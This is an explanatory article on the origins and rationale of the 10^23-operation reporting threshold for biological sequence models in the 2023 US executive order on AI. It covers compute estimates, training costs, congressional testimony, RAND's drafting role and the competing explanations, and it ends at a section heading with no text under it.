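# The 10^23 threshold for biological AI models in the 2023 US executive order: where it came from and why it was set there

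## What the order said and how training compute is counted

Executive Order 14110 was a US presidential directive on artificial intelligence that Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Section 4.2(b)(i) set two thresholds for which AI models developers had to report to the federal government (*Executive Order 14110*, Federal Register, 2023). The general threshold covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The biological threshold covered any model whose training took more than 10^23 operations on "primarily biological sequence data", which means strings of letters standing for DNA, RNA or proteins.

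Section 4.2(b) directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions that would make a model reportable, and to update them regularly, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The order's two figures applied only "until such technical conditions are defined", so Commerce could replace them without a new order. The order does not explain why either figure was chosen.

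The order defines "integer operation" and "floating-point operation" but not "biological sequence data" or "primarily". The research group Epoch AI took "primarily" to mean a majority. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, its survey of nearly a hundred such models, gives the example of Galactica-120B, a language model for science. Galactica-120B's training took more than 10^23 operations and its data included large protein and gene databases, but most of the data was text, so Epoch AI concluded that the biological threshold probably did not apply to it.

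### Operations, parameters and tokens

An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Under the order, operations on whole numbers (integers) and on numbers with a fractional part (floating-point numbers) counted equally, though the usual abbreviation, FLOP, stands for "floating-point operation". Training a model means feeding it data while a program adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of operations used in training.

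The order's two model thresholds count total operations, which are easy to confuse with a computer's speed. The clause right after them covers computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations *per second*. At full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10^23 operations in about 17 minutes and 10^26 in eleven and a half days. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, so the general threshold of 10^26 is a thousand times the biological one.

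Most large language models, and many of the larger biological ones, are transformers, a type of neural network for which there is a simple estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. A token is the unit of data a model processes, typically a fragment of a word in text or one amino acid in a protein. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which takes 2N operations. Working out how to change each parameter to reduce the error takes about twice as many, or 4N. The estimate comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which left out the operations that grow with the length of the text because they were a small part of the total in the models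 studied.

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of protein data takes 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 operations. This is 60% of the biological threshold, so the developer would not have had to report it. A model with 17 billion parameters trained on the same data would have exceeded the threshold. In 2023, researchers at Tsinghua University and the biotech company BioMap trained xTrimoPGLM-100B, which has 100 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^23 operations for this model, the same figure that Epoch AI reports.

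Epoch AI estimated that there were about 7 billion known protein sequences, averaging 200 amino acids each, or 1.4 trillion tokens in total. By the same calculation, training a 12-billion-parameter model on all of them once would take almost exactly 10^23 operations, the order's threshold.

*Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of the emissions from AI training, puts the formula's multiplier between 5 and 8. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, checked the formula against Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations and a detailed count gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed they actually reached. The two methods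 can differ by as much as a factor of two when some of the inputs are guesses.

An error of that size makes no difference for a model far from the threshold, but it could determine whether the 10-billion-parameter model described above exceeds it, since doubling 6 × 10^22 gives 1.2 × 10^23. Section 4.2 prescribed no method for counting compute and left open whether to include fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a narrower task. Including it usually makes little difference. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put fine-tuning at around 1% of the original run's compute, and at 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model.

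### What it cost to reach each threshold

NVIDIA's A100, a common chip for AI training in 2023, has a listed peak of 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format. Chips in a training run fall well short of their peak because they sit idle part of the time until data or results from other chips arrive. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% of peak as the normal range for language models. At 40%, an A100 performs about 4.5 × 10^17 operations an hour and would take about 222,600 hours, or 25 years, to reach 10^23. A cluster of 256 A100s would take 36 days at the same rate.

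Reaching the general threshold takes a thousand times as much, about 223 million chip-hours. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, on around 25,000 A100s, and a cluster of that size would take about a year to reach 10^26.

The cost of training depends on the hourly rental price of the chips, which varied. The table uses $1 to $2 an hour for an A100. It also gives Heim and Koessler's estimate for the H100, NVIDIA's newer chip, at $1.80 an hour. They calculated the cost of 10^26 operations, so the figure for 10^23 is one-thousandth of theirs.

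| Assumption | 10^23 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| A100 at 40% of peak, $1 to $2 an hour | $220,000 to $450,000 | $220 million to $450 million |
| H100 at $1.80 an hour (Heim and Koessler) | $70,000 | $70 million |

The cost in the H100 row is on the low side. Heim and Koessler call their price "rather optimistic", and their total implies about 7 × 10^14 operations per chip per second, around 70% of what an H100 can do in the 16-bit format. That is above the normal range, so the estimate makes more sense for 8-bit arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024), assumes 8-bit arithmetic, 40% efficiency and $2 per chip-hour, which also gives roughly $70 million for the general threshold.

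The xTrimoPGLM run suggests that biology labs paid more. According to Epoch AI, it used 768 A100s from 18 January to 30 June 2023. If the chips ran throughout, they performed 6 × 10^23 operations in 3 million chip-hours, about 18% of their peak speed. At that rate, 10^23 operations would take half a million chip-hours and cost $500,000 to $1 million at the same rental prices. So the chip time needed to cross the biological threshold in 2023 cost between $70,000 and $1 million, depending on the hardware and the skill of the team. This excludes salaries, failed runs and preliminary experiments.

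### Models that learn from sequences

DNA and RNA sequences are each written with four letters. Proteins are chains of amino acids, mostly of 20 kinds, each with its own letter. A gene's sequence determines the protein it encodes, so biologists can work out protein sequences from DNA, which is how they obtained most of the entries in the large protein databases.

A protein language model learns from these strings much as a language model learns from sentences. In one common method, the training program hides some letters and the model predicts them from the rest. Nobody needs to label the data, because the hidden letters are the answers. To predict them well, the model has to learn which positions vary together and which changes a protein tolerates, and those patterns reflect how proteins fold and what they do.

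Researchers then adapt the trained model to particular jobs. ESMFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, and ProGen generates new protein sequences. Other models estimate the effect of a mutation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein language models to predict how well variants would spread and evade immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The same abilities raise concern about misuse. Predicting which mutations evade immunity helps vaccine designers, but it could in principle also help someone trying to make a virus more dangerous.

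### Chatbots and biological design tools

By 2023 biosecurity researchers were worried about two different kinds of AI. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Jonas Sandbrink (2023) distinguished them by who gains which abilities from each. He introduced the term "biological design tools" for systems that learn from biological data and help design proteins or other biological agents.

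A chatbot gives more people access to what experts already know. It can explain a subject to a beginner, point out questions the beginner did not think to ask and help when an experiment fails. Sandbrink gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s. One hypothesis is that its lead scientist, a trained virologist, did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces, which is the kind of misunderstanding a chatbot can correct.

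A design tool mainly helps people who are already skilled, and it might let them do something new. Natural pathogens may face a trade-off between spreading easily and causing severe harm, and Sandbrink feared that design tools could one day get around it. In his terms, chatbots lower the barriers to misuse, while design tools raise the ceiling of harm. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, John Halstead makes the same distinction and argues that design tools will probably need their own policy response.

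There was little evidence for either danger at the time, and Sandbrink called the risks "still largely speculative". In the best-known test of chatbots, students without scientific training spent an hour using them to gather information about potential pandemic pathogens, but there was no comparison group using an ordinary search engine. The design tools of 2023 could produce only proteins with relatively simple, single functions, and turning any design into a working organism still took laboratory skill, time and money. Stephanie Batalis adds in *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that focusing only on AI can draw effort away from biosecurity gaps that exist regardless of AI.

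The order's two thresholds match this distinction only loosely. A chatbot would come under the general threshold if its training used enough compute, while a design tool would come under the biological threshold only if it also trained mainly on biological sequences. RFdiffusion, one of Sandbrink's examples of a design tool, learned from the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and it is unclear whether those count as sequence data. The boundary between the two kinds of AI also may not last. Sandbrink expected chatbots to make design tools easier to use, and thought that language models further trained on biological data might become the most powerful design tools.

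### Why regulators count compute

Regulators want to know what a model can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Developers can estimate its training compute, the number of operations training will take, before a large run begins because they plan their chips and data in advance. Heim and Koessler, who wrote the fullest defence of compute thresholds, add that a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model or its data. They also consider a compute threshold hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute while using the same methods generally ends up with a weaker model.

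Training compute is a weak measure of danger. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk, but each of these links is loose. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk". They would use a threshold as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and base decisions about safeguards on the results. The European Commission has expressed a similar reservation about using compute to decide which models count as general-purpose AI. In its 2025 guidelines, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, it described training compute as an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but the most suitable measure for now.

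Heim and Koessler's argument is about general-purpose models and applies only partly to biology. Scale does seem to help protein models. Epoch AI notes that xTrimoPGLM-100B beats smaller models on most benchmark tasks. But those benchmarks test abilities such as structure prediction, and a good score is weak evidence that a model could help make a pathogen more dangerous. Specialised tools also need less compute than chatbots to become highly capable, so the Nuclear Threat Initiative's report *Risky Business* warns that they could fall below a threshold meant for general models.

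Lowering the threshold to cover them gives up one of the advantages Heim and Koessler claim for compute, that it spares small developers. Only a handful of rich companies can afford a training run that costs $70 million or more, but a well-funded university group or a start-up could reach a threshold that costs $70,000 to $1 million to cross.

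## Before October 2023: the proposals that led to the clause

In 2023 witnesses told Congress that AI companies should have to tell the government about very large training runs, and that AI could help people make biological weapons. Section 4.2(b) of the order later combined these two arguments. Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation made both in September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order, but he did not propose a separate compute threshold for biological models.

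### Reporting large training runs

On 19 April 2023, Jason Matheny told a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity what the Defense Department could do about AI. Matheny was president of RAND, a non-profit research organisation that manages four research centres for the US government, and had worked on technology and national security in the White House. He suggested, among other things, using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models "above a certain size", according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

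The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, including the power to demand information from companies. The government could use it to require reports on AI without waiting for Congress to pass a new law. The executive order later relied on it.

Matheny's main concern was theft and misuse. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a short video about the testimony, Matheny (2023) said that the models he feared would most likely be stolen from the United States or built with American technology and chips. To keep advanced AI from "bad actors", he therefore grouped reporting with export controls on chips, identity checks on cloud customers before they train large models, and security requirements for developers. The government would have trouble protecting clusters and models it did not know about.

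In his written statement, Matheny gave examples of what "a certain size" might mean: more than 1,000 AI chips for a cluster, more than 10^27 "bit operations" for a training run and more than 100 billion parameters for a trained model.

A bit operation is probably a smaller unit than the operations counted in the order. Computers store numbers as strings of bits, and one way to compare workloads is to multiply the number of operations by the number of bits in each number. By that measure, 10^27 bit operations equal about 6 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers, or 1.25 × 10^26 on 8-bit numbers. Either result is close to the order's general threshold.

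The House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records a hearing two months later, on 22 June, at which Matheny was a witness. In his written testimony, he again proposed that companies report clusters, training runs and models. His example for clusters was still 1,000 chips, but his example for a training run was now more than 10^26 operations, the figure the order later used. He also called for risk assessments before training, and for safety evaluations and red-teaming (testing a model by deliberately trying to bring out harmful behaviour) before release.

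Many companies would have had to report a cluster without ever coming near the figure for a training run, because a cluster of 1,000 A100s running at 40% of peak speed would need about 25 years to perform 10^26 operations. None of the examples would have covered the biological models of the time. An American company could have trained even xTrimoPGLM-100B the same way without having to report anything, since the model used only 768 chips and 6 × 10^23 operations, and its 100 billion parameters equal Matheny's limit for models but do not exceed it.

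### Warnings about biological weapons

Matheny was also worried about biology. In March, Matheny (2023) had told another Senate committee that the threats from AI included the design of advanced biological weapons. In the April video he said that new cyber weapons and bioweapons "for which we don't have reliable defenses" kept him up at night.

The most specific warning came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023 (transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. Amodei said that some steps in making a biological weapon depend on knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and that this difficulty helps prevent attacks. He said the AI tools of 2023 could fill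 in some of those steps, "albeit incompletely and unreliably".

He then extrapolated to the systems he expected in two to three years, and said there was a "substantial risk" that they would fill in all the missing pieces, which would let many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. His evidence for the danger in 2023 was, by his own account, limited, and his forecast depended on AI continuing to improve at this task as it had been. Anthropic also had conflicting interests in regulation. It would have to comply with any new rules on powerful models, but those rules could favour a company that had already invested in safety testing.

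The testimony shows that people in government had heard this argument before the order. Amodei said that Anthropic had briefed a number of US officials, "all of whom found the results disquieting", but he did not name them. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had read the written testimony and repeated the two-year timeline in his opening remarks. Seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House days earlier, and Blumenthal called these "unspecific and unenforceable".

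Amodei's warning was mainly about general models such as Claude, because the obstacle he described was a lack of knowledge. He therefore asked Congress to secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the models on companies' servers, and to set up a testing and auditing regime for new and more powerful models.

Sandbrink's paper came out in June 2023, so officials could also have read its argument that biological design tools posed a different problem from chatbots. Anyone who accepted that argument had a reason to regulate models trained on biological data separately, whatever their size. The order did regulate them separately, and its wording suggests that the drafters knew the argument from this paper or from somewhere else.

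A year later, *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reviewed the warnings. It describes how they had reached the heads of the leading AI companies and Vice President Kamala Harris, but it qualifies its discussion of the consequences with "if true".

### Alstott's six recommendations

Alstott was a senior information scientist at RAND. He too had worked in the White House, at the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council. Before that he ran research programmes for the US intelligence community on subjects including AI and biosecurity. On 19 September 2023 he appeared before a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats.

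The senators were receptive. According to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), the chair, Margaret Hassan, said that Congress had paid too little attention to catastrophic risks, such as AI helping terrorists develop unconventional weapons. Mitt Romney, the senior Republican, said he was "more terrified" about AI than hopeful, but did not know whether controlling the supply of powerful chips was realistic.

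Another witness, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explained why biological weapons had become a larger concern even without AI. The American programme in the Second World War employed about 4,000 people, including more than 500 highly trained scientists, and officials then thought this was the smallest workable size. Aum Shinrikyo later completed many of the steps with a handful of scientists. Since then, Allen said, gene editing had become so cheap and simple that even amateurs could modify viruses.

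Alstott made a stronger claim than Amodei about what AI could already do. In his written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023), he said that existing models could help nonstate actors conceive, design and carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. He cited no experiment or study for this, and Amodei had described the same help as incomplete and unreliable two months earlier. Alstott expected better AI to keep lowering the barriers until one person could cause a pandemic that killed millions. Meanwhile, machines that make DNA were becoming cheaper and more common.

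His case for regulation followed the life of a model. Training begins with thousands of advanced chips in one place and costs millions of dollars. The developer then either offers the finished model through a controlled online service or publishes it in full, and after publication nobody can stop it from spreading. Alstott concluded that the government needed oversight of the hardware, the training and the release. He made six recommendations:

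1. The government should require reports on large computing clusters, for example those with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips. The clusters should also have adequate cybersecurity, and their operators should check who is running any computation large enough to be the training of a powerful AI.
2. Developers of powerful AI should have to protect their models against theft and leaks, during training and afterwards. This duty "could" apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and should cover the people who handle the hardware as well as those who handle the code.
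3. Independent assessors should examine whether these models threaten national security, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. They would assess the risks before training, test the model at regular intervals during training and review it again before release. If a model was not safe enough, its further development and release could wait until the developer had fixed the problem.
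4. The government should create a "safe harbor" in which companies and public bodies could tell one another about safety and security problems in their AI systems and work out solutions.
5. Companies that sell gene synthesis, or the machines for it, should have to check who their customers are. The rule should include laboratories that customers operate over the internet and synthesisers small enough for a laboratory bench.
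6. There should be a legal requirement to screen synthetic genetic material above a certain length, for example 50 base pairs, for its potential to cause disease. The government should support a universal, secure and continuously updated screening system.

Alstott described 10^26 operations as "several times larger than any AI system made before", so he meant the security duty for models that did not exist yet. His third recommendation, as worded, covered the same "frontier" models. Matheny had proposed the same figure in June, but as a threshold for reporting rather than for protecting and testing models.

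The fifth and sixth recommendations deal with biology, and neither depends on the size of an AI model. Gene synthesis is the manufacture of DNA from a written sequence, either by a company that ships it to the customer or by a machine in the customer's own laboratory. A base pair is one letter of DNA and its partner on the opposite strand. A piece of 50 base pairs is very short, enough to encode about 16 amino acids. Screening usually means comparing the order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. The low limit makes it harder to avoid screening by ordering a dangerous gene in small fragments and joining them.

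Screening has a clear advantage over a compute threshold for biological models. Someone who has used AI to design a dangerous protein or virus generally still needs the DNA to make it, and screening at that point works the same way whether the design came from a huge model, a tiny one or no AI at all. It also lets researchers train models without telling the government. However, a comparison with known pathogens may miss a new design that does not closely resemble any of them, and a good design tool might produce such a design.

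Alstott spoke about "broadly capable AI systems" and did not discuss models built specially for biology or give a compute figure for them. A biological model would have come under his second recommendation only if its training also took more than 10^26 operations, about 170 times as many as xTrimoPGLM-100B took.

### RAND's part in the drafting

In December 2023 the news site Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in writing the order. According to DailyAI's summary of the story the next day, *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), RAND consulted extensively on the order and helped to draft the final documents. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, described this as ordinary work for the organisation, which researches important topics and shares its "research, analysis and expertise with policymakers".

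Ted Cruz (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee and a political opponent of the order, gave a more detailed account in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024 demanding documents about RAND's role. Citing Politico, he wrote that Matheny had acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND helped with the drafting. A RAND spokesperson later said that RAND had given initial recommendations for some provisions, which Cruz considered an attempt to play down its work. According to the letter, Politico had reported that RAND's "senior information scientist" (Alstott's title) and some of his colleagues supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4, which contains both compute thresholds.

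RAND did not deny contributing. The disagreement was over how much it wrote and whether an outside organisation should have had that much influence. An AI researcher told Politico that RAND had gone beyond technical assistance and become an "influence operation", a remark that the conservative website Liberty Nation repeated. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) reports that House members raised a related concern in December 2023, asking how research from groups like RAND might affect the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the order required to work on testing AI models for safety.

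Cruz also claimed, too strongly, that the order "captures all six" of Alstott's recommendations. The third recommendation could have kept an unsafe model from being released, whereas section 4.2 required companies to report to the government but not to wait for its approval. The figure for computing clusters also changed. At peak speed in the 16-bit format, 10,000 A100s perform about 3 × 10^18 operations a second and 10,000 H100s about 10^19, so the order's limit of 10^20 was roughly 10 to 30 times higher than Alstott's example.

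| Proposal | Training run | Computing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Matheny, April 2023 | 10^27 bit operations | 1,000 AI chips |
| Matheny, June 2023 | 10^26 operations | 1,000 AI chips |
| Alstott, September 2023 | 10^26 operations | 10,000 advanced AI chips |
| The order, October 2023 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 on primarily biological sequence data | 10^20 operations per second |

Much of the criticism was about money. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder with a long-standing interest in risks from AI and pandemics, gave RAND $10.5 million in October 2023, the month of the order, for Matheny to spend at his discretion (*RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, 2023). He used it for technology policy training, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a fund for research on emerging technology and security. DailyAI put Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND that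 year at more than $15 million, for work on AI and biosecurity.

Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Most of its money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). There was a connection, though, because Moskovitz had been a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, and in September 2023 Anthropic had named Matheny to the trust that oversees the company.

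The Examiner's own documents, which cover an earlier period, show that Matheny brought in Ben Buchanan to help with AI policy while Matheny was at the White House. Buchanan came from a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, and he became one of Biden's main technology advisers. He replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The article does not discuss either compute threshold.

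Cruz's explanation was that the order would protect powerful, established AI companies. That might explain the general threshold, but it does little to explain the biological one. Anthropic and OpenAI sold general models trained mostly on text, so a reporting duty for university groups and biotech companies would not have protected them from their main competitors. The funder's interest in biosecurity explains the biological threshold better, but many people in Washington shared that interest by the autumn of 2023, so it is weak evidence about who wrote the clause.

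### Who proposed 10^23

The figure of 10^26 operations appeared in congressional testimony four months before the order and again six weeks before it. The origin of 10^23 is much less clear. Alstott did not propose it in his testimony, and neither Cruz in his letter nor DailyAI in its summary of the Politico story identifies who did.

RAND is a plausible source of the number. If Politico was right, RAND staff wrote substantial drafts for the part of the order that contains it. Alstott also knew both AI and biosecurity from his earlier career. However, when he set out his policy for AI and biology to a Senate committee in September, he relied on gene synthesis screening and proposed no special rule for biological models. This doesn't rule RAND out, because he may have changed his mind in the next six weeks. He also might not have told the committee the details of an unpublished order if he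 was helping the White House with it.

The final text did not copy all its numbers from RAND's public testimony, since the cluster figure is different. RAND's staff may have revised the numbers, or officials may have done so after receiving the drafts. Either group could also have added the biological threshold.

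## Why 10^23: the reasons offered and how they fit the figures

Officials gave a reason for the general threshold within days of the order, but no comparable explanation of the biological threshold has become public. Outside analysts have offered two reasons. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argued that specialised biological models could do serious harm in the near term. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the company Gladstone AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that a model needs less compute to learn about biological weapons if it trains on biological sequences. Judging by the figures, 10^23 may also have been chosen as a round number just above the compute used to train almost every biological model that existed in 2023.

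### What officials said

The account of the general threshold, 10^26 operations, comes from CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a set of extracts with comments by the think tank's staff, published on 2 November, three days after Biden signed the order. Paul Scharre, the director of studies, wrote that according to administration officials, whom he did not name, the threshold had "the aim of capturing future systems but not existing ones". Leaked information suggested that GPT-4's training had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold was roughly five times the training compute of the largest model Scharre had a figure for.

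Samuel Hammond's *White House Policy on AI* (2023), the economist's December testimony to a House subcommittee, gives a larger margin, putting the general threshold about a hundred times above GPT-4. That would mean GPT-4 took only 10^24 operations to train. The 25,000 A100 chips that OpenAI reportedly used would have finished such a run in less than four days at 40% of their peak speed. They would have needed about 74 days for 2 × 10^25 operations, a much more believable length for a company's most expensive training run. Scharre's five-fold margin is therefore the better guide to where the drafters placed the general threshold.

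The general threshold of 10^26 operations also fits the order's limit for computing clusters. Fist calculated in the CNAS comments that a cluster at the limit would contain around 50,000 of the best AI chips of 2023. Running at 30% of peak speed, it would reach 10^26 operations in about 40 days. It would pass the biological threshold of 10^23 in under an hour, so whoever chose that threshold evidently didn't have clusters of that size in mind.

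The clearest official reference to 10^23 after the order gives no reason for the figure. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that was to collect the reports, proposed a rule for models above the general threshold. Its notice in the Federal Register (2024) mentions the lower figure for biological models and adds that these models "will be addressed in a separate survey".

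BIS was probably thinking only of the general threshold when it wrote in the notice that the order's minimum threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use". Among biological models, this was also true of 10^23. But BIS made the remark to show that the rule would not burden small companies, arguing that only firms with "vast computing power" could reach the thresholds. That reasoning does not suit the biological threshold, which took far less computing power to reach.

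In a CBS interview reported by AlterNet, former Biden adviser Ben Buchanan pointed to the order's "long section on bio" and said the administration had been "very alert" to what AI models could do in biology. He also mentioned the benefits for medical research. By the time of the interview he was advising Anthropic, which had warned Congress about the biological risks of AI. His remarks help explain why the order covered biology, but not why it set the threshold at 10^23.

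### Specialised models and the drug-discovery study

In the same CNAS comments, Fist said the biological clause tries to catch "narrow" models, those built for one field, while the general threshold deals with general-purpose ones. He thought this made "a lot of sense" because narrow biological models were "a pretty clear way" for someone to cause great harm with AI in the near term. He was commenting as an outside analyst and did not attribute the reasoning to officials.

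As evidence, Fist pointed to an often-cited 2022 paper in which researchers took an AI system for finding new medicines and used it to find toxic molecules instead. He described this as running the system "in reverse". A drug-discovery system has to predict which molecules are toxic in order to avoid them, and the same predictions can be used to seek them out. The study illustrates how a useful specialised tool can become harmful without a large language model.

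The 2022 study is a poor illustration of the clause, however, because its system worked with small molecules, the kind of chemical compound found in most pills, and not with DNA, RNA or protein sequences. The system also needed too little compute to reach the biological threshold. Lowering the threshold would not have brought it under the clause, which applies only to models trained primarily on biological sequence data. A rule based on this study would have named chemical models too, or applied to models according to their purpose, whatever their size.

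A better example for Fist's general point came from the developers of xTrimoPGLM-100B, the large protein model from Tsinghua University and BioMap. Chen, Cheng and colleagues, in *xTrimoPGLM*, the preprint they posted in July 2023, also described a much smaller model for antibodies, the proteins that the immune system uses to recognise viruses and bacteria. It had 1 billion parameters and trained on just over 1 trillion tokens. The formula from the first section gives:

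6 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^21 operations

That is about one-seventeenth of the biological threshold. Yet the preprint reports that the model set records in predicting the structure of antibodies and how natural they look, and that it rivalled Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 on structure while running 6,000 times faster. These abilities are useful for making medicines and are not direct evidence about weapons, but they show how much a developer can get from a small model by choosing a narrow task.

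This supports a lower threshold for biology than for chatbots, but it also suggests that 10^23 was too high to cover many of the narrow models Fist had in mind. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, and say that data quality matters much more to what these tools can do. Dividing the general threshold by 100 would give 10^24. The order's biological threshold is 1,000 times lower than the general one, and neither Fist's comment nor the 2022 study explains the extra factor of ten.

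Fist's worry also fits the threshold poorly, because it was about near-term harm from models of a kind that already existed. If the drafters shared that worry, it is odd that they picked a number that almost no existing biological model exceeded. Heim and Koessler argue that a regulator who sets a threshold above all current models should do so because it believes that none of them has worrying capabilities yet. On that logic, the choice of 10^23 implies that the drafters were concerned about the next generation of biological models and had some confidence in the ones researchers were already using.

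### Learning from sequences directly

Harris argued for the lower threshold before the Canadian House of Commons industry committee. He described training compute as the best single indicator of what an AI system could do, though not a complete one. Better algorithms can get more out of the same amount of compute, so he wanted regulators to set any threshold rather than have legislators write it into the law. Training data also matters. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Harris said that systems trained on biological sequences will "learn for less computational power how to make a bioweapon", and that the order's lower threshold reflects this.

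This reasoning has some merit, because most of a chatbot's training text has nothing to do with proteins, whereas a protein language model trains only on protein sequences. If a general model at the 10^26 threshold devoted 0.1% of its training to biological sequences, it would perform 10^23 operations on them, as many as a purely biological model at the lower threshold. One could therefore defend the thousandfold ratio by assuming that sequences make up about a thousandth of a general model's data. Harris did not make this calculation, and there is no sign that the drafters did. Nothing in the order limits general models to 0.1%, a gap that Epoch AI noticed.

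The second half of Harris's statement goes too far. Training on sequences might help a model design a dangerous protein, but it does not teach the model how to make a weapon. Harris combined the dangers that Sandbrink had distinguished, although his argument about compute applies only to design tools.

How much compute a protein model needs is partly an empirical matter, and xTrimoPGLM's developers studied it in some detail. In a longer version of their paper, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *xTrimoPGLM*, measured how the error of a protein model falls as its training grows. They fitted the equation

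L = a × C^b

where L is the model's error on proteins that it did not see in training, C is the training compute and a and b are constants estimated from the data. Because b is negative, the error falls as compute rises, by a constant percentage each time compute doubles.

They fitted the curve to models with between 1 million and 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. By the usual formula, training these models took from 6 × 10^17 to 6 × 10^20 operations. The curve closely matched the error of the 100-billion-parameter model at the same number of tokens, after 6 × 10^22 operations. The error therefore fell smoothly as compute rose by five orders of magnitude, to just below the biological threshold. These results support Harris's assumption that compute matters in biology, but they show no sudden change near 10^23 that would make it a natural threshold.

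A comparison between models on either side of the threshold also shows a modest difference. ESM2-15B is a 15-billion-parameter protein language model that Meta's researchers published in 2022. Chen and colleagues report that it was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which implies 9 × 10^22 operations, a little below the threshold. They compared it with xTrimoPGLM-100B, which is above the threshold, on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about a missing amino acid. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

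On proteins quite unlike those in the training data, ESM2-15B scored 10.98 and xTrimoPGLM-100B scored 10.81 (lower is better), an improvement of less than 2%. On proteins more similar to the training data, the scores were 7.25 and 6.70, an improvement of about 8%. xTrimoPGLM-100B used several times as much compute as ESM2-15B, and its gain was real but hardly large enough to put the two models in different classes of danger.

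Perplexity doesn't directly measure practical ability, so the developers also tested the models on tasks such as predicting a protein's stability or which molecules it binds. Average scores for each group of tasks rose steadily as compute grew by successive multiples, but scores on individual tasks were less regular. During xTrimoPGLM's training, scores improved gradually on 44% of the tasks, improved suddenly after a slow start on 28%, and showed signs of getting worse with more compute on 12%. Since a dangerous ability would be an individual task rather than an average, it is hard to predict how much compute it would require.

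The design of a model can matter as much as its size. The July preprint cites MSA Transformer, which has only 110 million parameters but predicts protein structure about as well as ESM2-15B, a model with 136 times as many. It does this by processing groups of related proteins together, which lets it detect positions that change together, while ESM2-15B processes one protein at a time. For reasons like this, Heim and Koessler were uncertain whether compute thresholds make sense in biology at all. They thought such thresholds could suit large language models with a biological focus better than specialised tools, but found little research on scaling for either.

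Unlike Fist's explanation, Harris's accounts for the words "biological sequence data" in the clause. The clause excludes chemistry models and models of protein structure, as one would expect if the drafters were interested in large models that learn from sequences as chatbots learn from text. But his explanation includes no measurement of how much less compute such a model needs, so a tenfold, hundredfold or thousandfold reduction would fit it equally well.

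### A threshold just above existing models

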